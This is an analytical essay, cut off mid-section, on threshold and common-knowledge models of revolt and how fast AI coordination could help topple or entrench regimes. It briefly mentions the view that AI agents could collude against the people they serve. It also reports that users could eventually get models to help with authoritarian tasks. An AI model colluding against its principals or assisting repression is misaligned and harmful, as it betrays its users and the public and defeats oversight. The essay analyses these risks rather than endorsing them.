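# How faster machine coordination could change the stability of political regimes

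## How thresholds keep an unpopular regime in place

A regime is the people and institutions whose orders a country's inhabitants generally obey. Popularity helps keep a regime in place, but governments that most of their subjects privately disliked have lasted for decades, and some then collapsed within weeks. Since the 1970s, social scientists have explained both the endurance and the collapse by how each opponent's decision to act depends on what other opponents do. Police can arrest one protester far more easily than a million, so each opponent has reason to wait until enough others have acted, and the regime survives while they all wait.

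So far, a regime's waiting opponents have been people, who learn slowly what others are doing and can seldom bind themselves to a risky plan. AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction) may be able to observe one another, exchange messages and make binding promises almost instantly, whether they act for citizens, officers and rulers or for themselves. How this would affect a regime depends on why its opponents are waiting.

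### A riot of one hundred people

The standard model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It applies to any choice between joining and staying out where the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must already be acting before that person will act. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will riot alone. A threshold depends on more than political opinion, because it is the point at which the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, exceed the costs. A furious clerk with a family to feed may therefore have the same threshold as a bored teenager with no politics.

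Suppose there are 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A cascade is a series of decisions like this, in which each group that acts brings out the next.

Suppose the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen by only a hundredth of a point. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting that a crowd of radicals rioted in the first case, and that a lone troublemaker broke a window while respectable people watched in the second. Because the two crowds differ by only one person, inferring a crowd's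 mood from its behaviour can be badly misleading.

The response curve F(x) is the share of the population willing to act when it sees a share x acting. If a share r(t) is acting now, the share acting at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Participation grows when F(x) is larger than x and shrinks when F(x) is smaller. It stops changing at an equilibrium, where F(x) = x. A tipping point is a level above which participation grows by itself and below which it shrinks.

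According to Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), a cascade reaches everybody if, at every level of turnout short of the whole group, the number of people whose thresholds are met exceeds the number who have turned out. If this fails at any level, the cascade stops before it reaches everybody.

This fragility does not depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its spread. About six people out of 100 end up rioting when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly all do when it is just over. Chance has a similar effect when random crowds of 100 gather in a city whose inhabitants have evenly spaced thresholds. In this case, 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody with threshold 1. So more than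 half the crowds produce one rioter or none, even though the city is very riot-prone.

### The example population

No country has one citizen at each threshold. A more useful example for thinking about regimes is the following hundred citizens, most of whom would march against their government if enough others did.

| Threshold | Citizens | Total willing to act at that turnout, F(x) |
|---|---|---|
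| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 |
| 20% | 21 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 60 |
| 40% | 20 | 80 |
| Never join | 20 | 80 |

On an ordinary day, the two citizens with threshold 0 protest. Everyone else needs to see more than two protesters before joining, so turnout stays at two. These two are a committed minority, a group that keeps to one choice whatever others do and may tip the rest into following, though here they are too few to tip anyone.

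Suppose that 19 people protest one day. Only nine citizens are willing to join a protest of that size, so nine turn out the next day. Seven of those nine need turnout of at least 10%, so they then stay home too, and turnout falls to 2. Suppose instead that 20 people protest. That is enough for the 21 citizens with a threshold of 20%, so turnout rises to 30, then 60, then 80, where it stays because the last 20 citizens never join. The tipping point is therefore 20, and a 20th protester on the first day raises the eventual turnout from 2 to 80.

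Many people oppose this government, but it survives because 18 extra people would have to turn out before the crowd was large enough to meet their own thresholds. Such people have sometimes turned out by accident. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) describes the streets of Petrograd on the day the Russian Revolution of February 1917 began. Residents were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for a distraction, and women workers had left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The combined crowd brought down the dynasty within four days.

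Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who usually follow their thresholds but occasionally join too early or stay home too long. A low rate of these errors could also start cascades in groups that would otherwise have stayed inactive, and chance had stronger effects in larger groups.

The tipping point can also fall toward the current turnout. Suppose the police in the example relax, so that every threshold above zero falls by ten points. Nine citizens will now protest unprompted. Turnout settles at 9 and the tipping point is 10, so one more protester raises turnout to 30 and then to 80. Kuran explains the French Revolution of 1789 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 largely in this way. Louis XVI and his officials had lost the will to repress. The Shah of Iran, hoping to pre-empt American pressure over human rights, had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians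 before military tribunals. Theories that trace revolutions to unpopular measures have trouble with these cases, because the measures were popular.

### Why revolutions surprise almost everyone

The table above lists everybody's threshold. Nobody in a real country has such a table, and Kuran's theory offers an explanation. It distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Preference falsification occurs when social or official pressure leads people to publicly support what they privately oppose.

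In Kuran's model, a person with private preference p who publicly declares y receives R(y) + N(y, p). R(y) represents the rewards and punishments that other people attach to the declaration, and it improves as that side gains supporters. N(y, p) represents the comfort of being honest, and it shrinks as y moves away from p. The sum leaves out the benefit of living under a better government because Kuran assumes that people disregard it, since one ordinary person's declaration has almost no influence on which government prevails. A citizen changes sides when the sum for opposing exceeds the sum for supporting, and those who most dislike the regime switch first. Some supporters also matter more than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote district, and officers deciding whether to back a coup have their own thresholds.

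Everyone in the example country can count the two protesters, but nobody, including the ruler, can see the other 78 citizens who would join them. Real revolutions have likewise surprised people who had excellent information, a lot to lose from a mistake, or both. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, did not expect his own generation to see the Russian revolution.

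Kuran (1991), in *Now Out of Never*, extended the account to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. East Europeans had given their governments "an aura of invincibility" by hiding their dislike of them. Kuran's later article *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) predicts that revolutions will continue to come as surprises.

Better opinion research would help predict an uprising less than one might expect. Even if everyone answered honestly, a poll showing that 80 of 100 citizens want the government gone could describe a country where only 2 people protest for another generation or one that erupts next week. The outcome depends on how many others each of the 80 needs to see protesting before joining in, which they may not know themselves until the protests begin.

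The revolution looks inevitable afterwards. Once 80 people are in the street, it is safe to mention old grievances, and latecomers have good reason to claim that they turned against the old order years before. Historians then find many apparent causes. Kuran accepts that discontent can create the conditions for a revolution, but argues that more anger will not start one as long as even the angriest citizens think it too dangerous to go first. He cites supporting research by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between the level of collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and the degree of mass discontent.

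The theory has an obvious weakness: if nobody can observe thresholds, no event could count against it. Its defenders can explain any outcome by saying afterwards that the regime had or had not reached its tipping point. Kuran also deals only with revolutions that nobody anticipated, so the three main cases cannot show how common such surprises are.

An early attempt to test the threshold model directly concerned family planning. Granovetter reports that a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier used monthly records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted it. Dozier estimated thresholds from personal characteristics in 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but it did worse when they explained less. Some of the characteristics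 dated from after the period began, so the success is partly circular. Still, it suggests that the model can work with good data on thresholds, which secret police and revolutionaries have generally lacked.

### Why one public event does more than many private messages

Suppose every citizen in the example privately receives a truthful letter saying that 80 people would march if 40 did. Each reader now knows how widespread the willingness is. But a reader who needs 30 companions doesn't know whether those 30 got the letter, or whether they think that others got it, so staying home is still the safe choice.

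The letter does not create common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may know nothing about what the others know. This difference can change how people behave.

Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and promises to ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each diner then reasons that the other would have wiped immediately after seeing only clean faces, so the other must see a messy one. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Both already knew that at least one person was messy, but without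 the announcement neither could have worked out that their own face was.

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) treats rebellion as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part if enough others do. In a free-rider problem, by contrast, each person would rather stay home however many others go, so better communication alone would not solve it. If rebellion is mostly a coordination problem, people care about what others know, and publicity is worth fighting over.

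Egypt's governments seem to have understood this. They held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and Anwar Sadat's attempt to raise it in 1977 set off major riots. Later the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Buyers could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they could not infer from this, as they could from a new price, that everyone else had noticed too.

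Chwe finds the same gap in an American election. In 1996 Bob Dole's presidential campaign paid for more than ten thousand telephone calls attacking a rival's tax plan, and a spokesperson defended them as messages that matched the campaign's television commercials. Even if the words matched, a voter who got a call had little idea whether anybody else had received one, while a person watching a commercial knows that other people are watching it.

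Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. Chwe's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* recounts a study in which the researcher Arias tested whether a soap opera could change villagers' attitudes to violence against women. Villagers who heard it on a CD player at home showed no significant change, but attitudes did change when the programme was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Expressing a new attitude is much less dangerous than facing riot police, so the study is only weak evidence about revolutions.

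Common knowledge could also restart the riot that stopped at one person. In Granovetter's model, people respond only to what others have already done, so the two people in the square with threshold 2 see only the instigator and stay out. If those two can talk, and each can count on the other, then each has the two companions they need and both join. That makes three rioters, which is enough to bring in the person with threshold 3, and the cascade runs all the way to 100.

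In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1996) models people who use a social network to tell one another their thresholds, and concludes that the classic bandwagon models overstate fragility. According to the abstract of the published version, the extreme sensitivity to the first few thresholds depends heavily on the assumption that communication is never reciprocal. Chwe's *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000) divides people into stages, from initial adopters to late ones. A network helps people in each stage learn about the earlier stages, and it creates common knowledge within each stage.

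More information does not always help the opposition. In *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, Barberà and Jackson (2016) model a population that may revolt when its members know either very little or a lot about one another. If each person learns only how willing a few others are to revolt, the only remaining equilibrium can be that nobody takes part. Barberà and Jackson also argue that mass protests carry information that easy messages may not, because turning up is harder than sending a message.

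### Where the model is too simple

The example population has fixed thresholds, but Granovetter noted that real thresholds depend on the situation and can change as it unfolds. The arrival of a large police force, for example, makes rioting more dangerous, though it also makes rioting more attractive to some ideologically minded people. If every threshold above zero in the example rose by ten points, a turnout of 20, which would have grown to 80, would instead fall to 9 and then to 2.

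A ruler sends the police and also watches the size of the crowd, but that calculation treats the police as an outside condition. The equation r(t+1) = F(r(t)) has no ruler who counts 15 people in the square and arrests six of them, or who makes a concession when the count reaches 18. This is probably the most serious omission for the question of faster coordination, because whatever lets opponents find one another sooner may also let the ruler find them sooner.

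The model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. Real crowds are more scattered. Granovetter notes that the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. People also watch their friends more closely than they watch strangers. Suppose someone has a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting. If the others were all strangers, this person would not join. But if the person has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendships can also stop a cascade. In simulations of the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, where all 100 would otherwise riot, adding friendships usually made a single rioter the most common result.

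Finally, people who join in the 1978 model never leave. The fall from 19 to 2 in the example depends on people dropping out, and Macy and Evtushenko point out that this became possible only in a follow-up article in 1983. Some people may even leave because a protest has grown. Granovetter mentions cautious rioters who join at 50% participation and leave at 90% because they fear that such a large riot will bring reprisals.

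### A barrier that protects good and bad regimes

Thresholds stabilise a regime only against small disturbances. In the example, any turnout below 20 dies away by itself, so the government can ignore it without being popular or especially brutal. Above 20, the same thresholds make the protest grow. Kuran proposes a measure of this hidden danger called revolutionary potential, which is the size of the swing that a revolution would bring minus the push needed to start it. For the example population that is 78 minus 18, or 60 points out of a possible 100. After the ten-point fall in thresholds it is 71 minus 1, or 70. An observer in the street could not see either figure, only two protesters in the first case and nine in the second.

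The same arithmetic applies whether or not the regime deserves to survive. An elected government may be safe partly because ambitious officers are each waiting for the others to move. A group can also settle into behaviour that hardly any member wants. Granovetter cites a study of delinquent boys in which most had no great wish to steal cars, but none could say so without losing face.

Public gatherings can also either support a regime or threaten it. Chwe mentions the Friday midday prayer in Islam, which can display loyalty to the political order but can also give rebels their best opportunity, because the men of the community are all in one place. Public executions in Europe were meant to terrify the crowds who gathered, but the crowds sometimes freed the condemned. Kuran suggests that one reason revolutionary governments turn on people who marched for them may be that, having seen one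 regime's support vanish in weeks, they fear a countermovement would be unstoppable once tolerated. A technology that makes it easier for democrats to coordinate under a dictatorship would, other things being equal, also make it easier for plotters to coordinate under a democracy.

### What machines could change

Faster machines might change the speed of observation, the power to commit, or who acts, with quite different effects on the example population. If every citizen learned the exact turnout every second, they would see that it was two, and turnout would stay there. Higher turnouts would only play out sooner, with 20 growing to 80 and 19 fading. Faster observation matters mainly when someone else, such as the ruler, is racing to respond.

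The power to make conditional commitments matters more. A conditional commitment is a binding promise to act if, and only if, a stated number of others are bound to act too. The two people in the square needed this, because it means nobody has to go first. Replacing human actors with machines could matter even more. A machine that guards a palace or processes arrest warrants may have no fear of prison and no friends in the crowd, and its threshold, if it has one, may be whatever its maker or owner chose.

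These possibilities have led to four views. The first is that instant coordination makes regimes easier to topple, because opponents could find one another and bind themselves to act before the police could respond. The second is that machines will entrench whoever already rules, by spotting crowds before they form and by replacing the soldiers and officials whose obedience rulers now have to keep. The third is that slow communication was never the main obstacle, and that fear, force and weak organisation will hold people back however fast their messages travel. The fourth counts human control of AI systems as a regime and holds that it is the one most at risk, because AI agents could collude against the interests of the people they serve or of the public.

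## The view that instant coordination makes regimes easier to topple

Suppose each of the hundred citizens in the example population has told an AI agent on their phone how many others would have to march before they would join. One evening the agents exchange these numbers and find within seconds that each of 80 people would march if the other 79 did. The agents bind all 80 to be in the square at noon the next day, so the police see two protesters at 11:59 and 80 a minute later.

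The strongest form of this view is that if opponents could coordinate instantly, a government could no longer survive just because each of them was waiting for the others to act. Any ruler whom enough people privately wanted gone might be a day away from losing power.

This view combines two claims. The first, about speed, is that opponents who can see and respond to one another's actions within seconds will turn a small protest into a large one before the ruler can react. The second, about commitment, is that opponents who can make binding conditional promises do not need to hold a small protest first.

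Hardly anyone makes both claims about governments. Economists have argued for the speed claim in finance and for the commitment claim in markets and climate policy. Writers who discuss dissidents mostly expect agents to take over the tedious work of organising. Anyone who wants the whole view has to assemble it from arguments made for other purposes, and some of these apply to politics better than others.

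### What speed changes

Each step of the response curve is a round. Faster rounds alone leave the example population at two protesters, but they start to matter when the protest has to grow before the government can respond. In one scenario, an accident brings 20 people into the street, just enough for the protest to grow, and the government needs ten days to organise a crackdown. The crackdown makes marching more dangerous, which raises every threshold above zero. How far it must raise them depends on how many people are already out.

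| Turnout | Reached with weekly rounds | Reached with hourly rounds | Rise in thresholds that sends all but two home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Day 0 | Hour 0 | Any rise |
| 30 | Day 7 | Hour 1 | More than 10 points |
| 60 | Day 14 | Hour 2 | More than 30 points |
| 80 | Day 21 | Hour 3 | More than 40 points |

With weekly rounds, the crackdown arrives when 30 people are marching. If it raises thresholds by 20 points, only nine citizens march in the next round, and only the original two in the round after that. With hourly rounds, turnout has already been at 80 for almost ten days when the crackdown arrives. It changes nothing, because even the most cautious marchers now need a turnout of only 60. But a government that could respond within the hour would win at either speed, so the opponents gain only if they speed up more than the ruler does.

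Faster rounds would also help protesters if each round carried a small probability of a chance jump in turnout, like the mistakes that could set off cascades in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations. If the probability of a jump from 2 protesters to 20 or more is 1 in 1,000 per round, the average wait is 1,000 rounds, which is about 19 years with weekly rounds and 42 days with hourly ones.

This holds only if the accidents arise from the interaction itself, for example because people misjudge the crowd or agents misread one another's messages. More rounds then mean more accidents. But faster rounds do not make outside events, such as food queues and factory lockouts like those in Petrograd, more frequent. If such an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given week, the average wait is about 19 years however often people communicate. Even the mistakes may increase more slowly than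 the number of rounds. Somebody who feels reckless at nine o'clock probably still feels reckless at ten, so the 168 hours in a week do not provide 168 independent chances of a mistake.

### What commitment changes

A cascade starts with an empty street and grows, so in the example it stops at 2, the lowest equilibrium. To reach the other equilibrium, at 80, the crowd would have to pass through every turnout from 3 to 19, and at each of these more people would leave than join.

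Conditional commitments can start from full participation and work downwards. Each citizen promises to march if at least a certain number of people are bound to march. Software collects the promises, starts with all 100 citizens on the list, and removes anyone whose condition is not met. The 20 who will never join drop out immediately. The other 80 stay, because none of them requires more than 40 marchers, and their promises all become binding at the same moment. This is the highest equilibrium for the same people and thresholds, and nobody has to join a small crowd first and hope that it grows.

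Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a general version of this procedure for countries cutting emissions in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. Country i submits a function c_i, which gives the least it will do for each combination of actions by the others. The mechanism then computes the largest set of actions a* for which a_i* ≤ c_i(a*_-i) for every country, where a*_-i means the actions of all the others, and each country must do at least its part. For example, country A might offer to match every two units of global cuts with one of its own, up to ten, while B, C and D each offer eight if the global total reaches 30. All four offers are satisfied when A cuts 10 units and the others cut 8 each, for a total of 34, and these commitments become binding without a treaty.

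If players' preferences meet certain conditions, no group of players could do better by breaking away from this game's stable outcomes. Heitzig and colleagues emphasise that rational countries could therefore cooperate from the start, rather than raising their ambition gradually. Their simulated learning agents did clearly better with the mechanism than without negotiations, but fell short of the theoretical best. The simulations also assumed that everyone complied.

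In the example, 18 signatures are enough for a revolt if they all come from the 28 citizens with thresholds of 10% or 20%. Together with the two regular protesters, the signers make 20, which is enough to start an ordinary cascade. But if only the 20 citizens with thresholds of 40% sign, nothing happens, because even with the regular protesters they make only 22. An organiser who can collect only a few signatures should therefore seek them from the regime's least cautious opponents.

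People can already make conditional promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of an agreement among US states, in which each state commits to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Such promises are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they commit a person to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

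AI agents might help people organise against a regime. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents make it much easier to find out what people want, enforce commitments and verify identity, so that schemes that once worked only in theory become practical at scale. Conspirators need all three, because they have to learn how many others must join before each person will, hold one another to their word and keep police informers out. However, the paper is about activities such as shopping, hiring and buying houses, where a court can usually enforce a contract. No court will punish a neighbour who fails to turn up for an illegal march, so agents can help conspirators enforce commitments only if software can make such promises credible in some other way.

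They also warn that people cannot fully state their own preferences, even about television programmes. A citizen may well know less about how many others they would need with them to face riot police. The example allows for large mistakes of this kind, because someone who told the agent they needed 40 people but really needs 70 will still find 80 in the square. A plan that only just reached its target could fail much more easily.

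### Assurance contracts and the cost of signing

The human precedent for these promises is the assurance contract, under which people pledge to contribute to something but owe nothing unless enough others pledge too. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way. The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike to explain the appeal and the weakness of such contracts in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*.

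If the townspeople build the dike together, each gains 900. Someone who stays home while the others build gains 950, and someone who tries to build without the others loses 100. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Staying home is therefore better whatever the others do. The mayor then announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. Someone who comes when too few others do now gets 0 instead of losing 100, but a person still gains 50 more by staying home while the others build.

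The mayor then announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. Now nobody can stay home and still get a dike, so if all the others agree, the last person gains by agreeing too. But nobody agreeing is also an equilibrium. If walking to the town hall takes even a little effort, anyone who expects the plan to fail does best to stay home, which makes it fail.

This is a serious problem for the noon march. The software can find the equilibrium at 80 only after people have filed their promises, and filing one may be dangerous because the secret police would want a list of people willing to overthrow the government. If each citizen waits to see whether others will sign, commitment hasn't solved the original problem, because people are still waiting for each other before they act.

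Tabarrok's solution is to pay people for signing contracts that fail. In a dominant assurance contract, an entrepreneur chooses a required number of signers K, a price S and a bonus F. If fewer than K people sign, the entrepreneur pays each signer F. If K or more sign, each signer pays S and the entrepreneur provides the good. Suppose the good is worth $100 to each person and costs each signer $80, as in Tabarrok's example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). If everyone must sign for the contract to succeed, a signer gains $20 when all the others sign and the bonus when they don't, while a person who refuses gets nothing either way. Signing is then the best choice whatever a person expects the others to do, so the contract no longer fails just because people expect it to.

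Some laboratory evidence supports the idea. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested a version that paid the bonus only to early contributors. They found that it increased both early contributions and the number of projects that reached their targets. According to a comment on *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund*, the published success rates were 44% without bonuses and 67% with them. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok concluded from several years of such experiments that the bonuses work.

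Dominant assurance contracts work less well when the organiser does not know how much people value the good. If each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Tabarrok calculates that a profit-maximising entrepreneur who can produce the good at no cost will design a contract that succeeds only half the time. The essay *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts* adds that the entrepreneur's profit grows only with the square root of the number of people involved, which is discouraging for projects that serve a whole country. It suggests that highly capable AI might do better by predicting what people value and by using agents whose code others can read.

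It is harder to compensate people for a failed revolt than for a failed dike project. A sponsor abroad could promise money to everyone who signed up for a march that never reached its target, but the money would have to make up for the risk of being on the list of participants. A prison sentence cannot be refunded like a failed pledge in the crowdfunding experiments. A plot in a country of millions also cannot require every citizen to sign, so people can still leave the marching to others. The threshold model excludes this free riding by assuming that people will want to join once they see enough others marching. If real opponents would rather stay home however many others march, conditional promises alone will not bring them out.

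### What bank runs suggest about revolts

The closest formal analogue to the claim about speed is in finance. Depositors and traders, like protesters, have to guess what others will do, and they already have machines that help them act on their guesses. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) models traders who must either run, by selling or withdrawing, or stay. Staying always costs c, and earns b if there is no crisis. Running pays 0 either way. The market's resilience, θ, is the share of traders who can run before a crisis follows. Each trader sees only a noisy estimate of θ. If every attempt to run succeeds, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below c/b.

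AI gives traders better information, and so more precise estimates of θ. This makes their behaviour more abrupt without changing the level of resilience at which a crisis occurs. Almost everyone stays when resilience is just above that level and runs when it is just below. Shared data and similar AI models can also create additional equilibria, because all the traders react to the same public signals.

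Speed changes the critical level itself. Suppose AI traders, who make up a share μ of the market, always get out in time when they run, while humans succeed only with probability p. The critical level becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, a market of human traders has a crisis when its resilience is below 0.30. When half the traders are AI systems, this threshold rises to 0.40. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive with only human traders but fail if half were AI systems, even though nobody's preferences or information had changed. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb many small shocks, making ordinary days calmer, but they think crises that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

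They want the authorities to speed up too. Regulators should build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms to find out how the firms would react to an intervention, and keep a register of the AI that firms use for critical functions. Central banks should also set up lending facilities that start automatically when prices fall by a certain amount. If traders know that the central bank will step in at that point, they have no reason to prepare for a deeper fall. A ruler could make a similar conditional commitment by promising concessions or threatening force once a crowd reached a certain size.

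But the analogy between a bank run and a revolt fails on the most important point, the incentive to go first. The first depositor to leave a failing bank gets their money back and the last may lose everything, so speed gives people a reason to go early, whereas the first person to join a revolt is in more danger than anyone who joins later. Faster execution doesn't change that, and the formula has no term for it. The model fits better once a government is visibly failing. Its officers and officials are then in the position of depositors, because those who desert early may be welcome under the next government while those who stay to the end may go to prison. The speed claim is therefore more convincing about how fast a failing regime collapses than about what starts the collapse.

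Recent experiments with AI agents include both a bank run and a case more like the start of a revolt. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) reports on agents based on seven large language models in simulated financial settings. In one setting, 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that could survive if they stayed. They could not communicate or make agreements, and they brought the bank down in 77% of runs. In another, 15 investors decided whether to pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges, and got their money back if it failed. Like protesters, they took a risk by committing early and waiting for others, yet 77% of the projects went ahead without any special mechanism. The refund seems to have made agents much more willing to go first, though the two settings also differed in other ways.

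Fu and colleagues then let the agents make binding commitments. When depositors could form their own coalitions, whose members could leave only after giving notice, the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Coalitions also worked best for crowdfunding. In every setting, success depended on getting many agents to commit early, before defensive behaviour by some agents led others to do the same. Paying agents to commit was less effective overall. These payments were due only if the bank or project succeeded, whereas payments under Tabarrok's contract are due only if it fails, so the result does not test his contract.

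These results support the commitment claim only if something enforces the commitments. In the experiment, the simulation enforced them and also prevented agents from lying about what they disclosed. The depositors were also promising to stay, and their coalitions rescued the existing institution. A ruler's officers could make the same kind of binding promise to one another not to desert.

The experiment also bears on Richard Ngo's essay *Power Lies Trembling*, which describes a revolt as many simultaneous decisions by people who think alike. Each person's choice to join makes it more likely that others are joining too, even if none of them can communicate. Copies of one AI model should be much more alike than any two citizens, so they might be able to coordinate without contracts. But thinking alike can just as easily lead all the depositors at a bank to withdraw their money. Within each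 run of the experiment, every depositor was the same model, and most of the banks still failed.

### What agents might do for dissidents and citizens

Alex Gladstein's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) describes the foundation's efforts to train activists to use personal agents, which can do tasks such as research, design and contacting people for them. Gladstein says that dissidents can now complete projects in minutes or hours that used to take weeks or months, and for ten or a hundred dollars instead of ten thousand or more.

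Gladstein thinks that activists may gain more from this than dictators, because dictators already have public relations firms, investigators and banks, and most dissident groups have none of these. An organisation of twenty people in Turkey could feed its meeting transcripts and staff updates into what Gladstein calls an organisational brain. Its leaders could then ask how the group had responded to a particular government move and get a draft report within minutes. To protect such groups from surveillance, the foundation offers models that run in sealed computing environments, where the company operating the machines cannot read what users write. Gladstein also argues that activists need models they can download and run themselves, since a corporation can cut off their access or hand over their data.

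This is an advocate's account of the foundation's own programme, and it contains no measurements of what the activists achieved and no claims about cascades or binding promises. In the example population, a better-run opposition would still have two people in the street unless its work lowered other citizens' thresholds or brought out 18 more of them. It might do either, for instance by offering legal help to people who are arrested, but this would be ordinary political organising at a lower cost.

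The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar address coordination more directly in a paper on AI agents and democracy from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They argue that groups often fail to act together partly because coordinating takes so much mental effort. Adapting Oscar Wilde's complaint about socialism, they say that defending democratic freedoms collectively takes too many evenings. Agents could do this work for people. A defensive agent could hide its owner's digital traces from governments and companies, and a civil society organisation could use agents to consult millions of members and form coalitions with the members' own agents.

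Lazar and Cuéllar focus mainly on citizens of democracies who want protection from powerful companies and overreaching officials, and they expect the same technology to give rulers new tools of surveillance and control. They also think citizens should do some political activities themselves, partly because taking part involves effort or risk and so lets people show how widely a commitment is shared. Barberà and Jackson's argument that marches reveal more than easy messages depends on the same effort or risk. If an agent can add its owner's name to a protest in a second, a million names may be weak evidence of how many people would turn up, and citizens who need to see real companions before they march would still lack them.

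## The view that machines entrench whoever already rules

On the second view, governments will use computing power to become harder to remove than any regime before them, and they can afford more of it than most of their opponents can. Bringing 80 citizens to a square at noon does not remove a government whose soldiers are willing to clear the square. Machines could also carry out orders that people would refuse, find the boldest opponents before anyone follows them, and make a government look stronger than it is.

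### Soldiers who can refuse

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people are often unwilling to be as cruel as the autocrat would like. An autocrat served by AI systems would not face this limit. A swarm of armed drones could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Amodei's main fear about such weapons, in democracies too, is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

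This matters even for rulers who never order an atrocity, because soldiers and clerks also have thresholds. Suppose a palace guard of 1,000 has the same mix of thresholds as the example population, where a guard's threshold is the share of the force that must already be refusing orders before that guard refuses too. Twenty guards refuse from the start. If some accident raises that number to 200, refusal spreads until 800 guards are refusing orders.

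The ruler then replaces 600 guards with machines, taking the same proportion from every group. Of the 400 people left, 320 might still refuse if enough others did, but they make up only 32% of the force, machines included. The 80 who would refuse only if they saw 40% refusing will therefore obey. That leaves 240 who might refuse, too few for the 120 who need to see 30%. The same reasoning rules out the guards who need 20% and then those who need 10%, leaving only eight who refuse. The remaining guards are no more loyal than before, but in this example a general mutiny becomes impossible once machines hold more than half the posts.

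If the guards paid attention only to their human colleagues, refusal would spread among them as before. The outcome would then depend on whether 600 machines could hold the palace alone. Nobody has tested this with soldiers, and Amodei acknowledges that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous.

Governments have gone further in replacing the people who watch and read. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two leading scholars of Chinese censorship. Roberts recalled that when they began studying it, censorship was mostly done by large numbers of people reading posts. Governments had to recruit, train and monitor these people, whose interests might differ from the ruler's. Automation could reduce some of these difficulties.

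A ruler who relies on machines also depends on whoever supplies and controls them. Pan pointed out that a government running its surveillance on Chinese or American models could lose that surveillance if the Chinese government or an American company withdrew access. A model might also refuse an order because its maker trained it to. So far this safeguard looks weak. Truex mentions tests by Andy Hall, who found that users could eventually get AI models to help with authoritarian tasks. Whoever controls the machines may also be able to seize power from the ruler who bought them.

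### Finding the people who would go first

In the example population, cascades start with the two regular protesters and the seven citizens with a threshold of 10%. If the police arrest all nine, nobody protests on an ordinary day. If an accident then puts 20 people in the street, turnout settles at the 21 citizens with a threshold of 20%, because the next group needs 30 people. Before the arrests, the same accident would have led to a march of 80.

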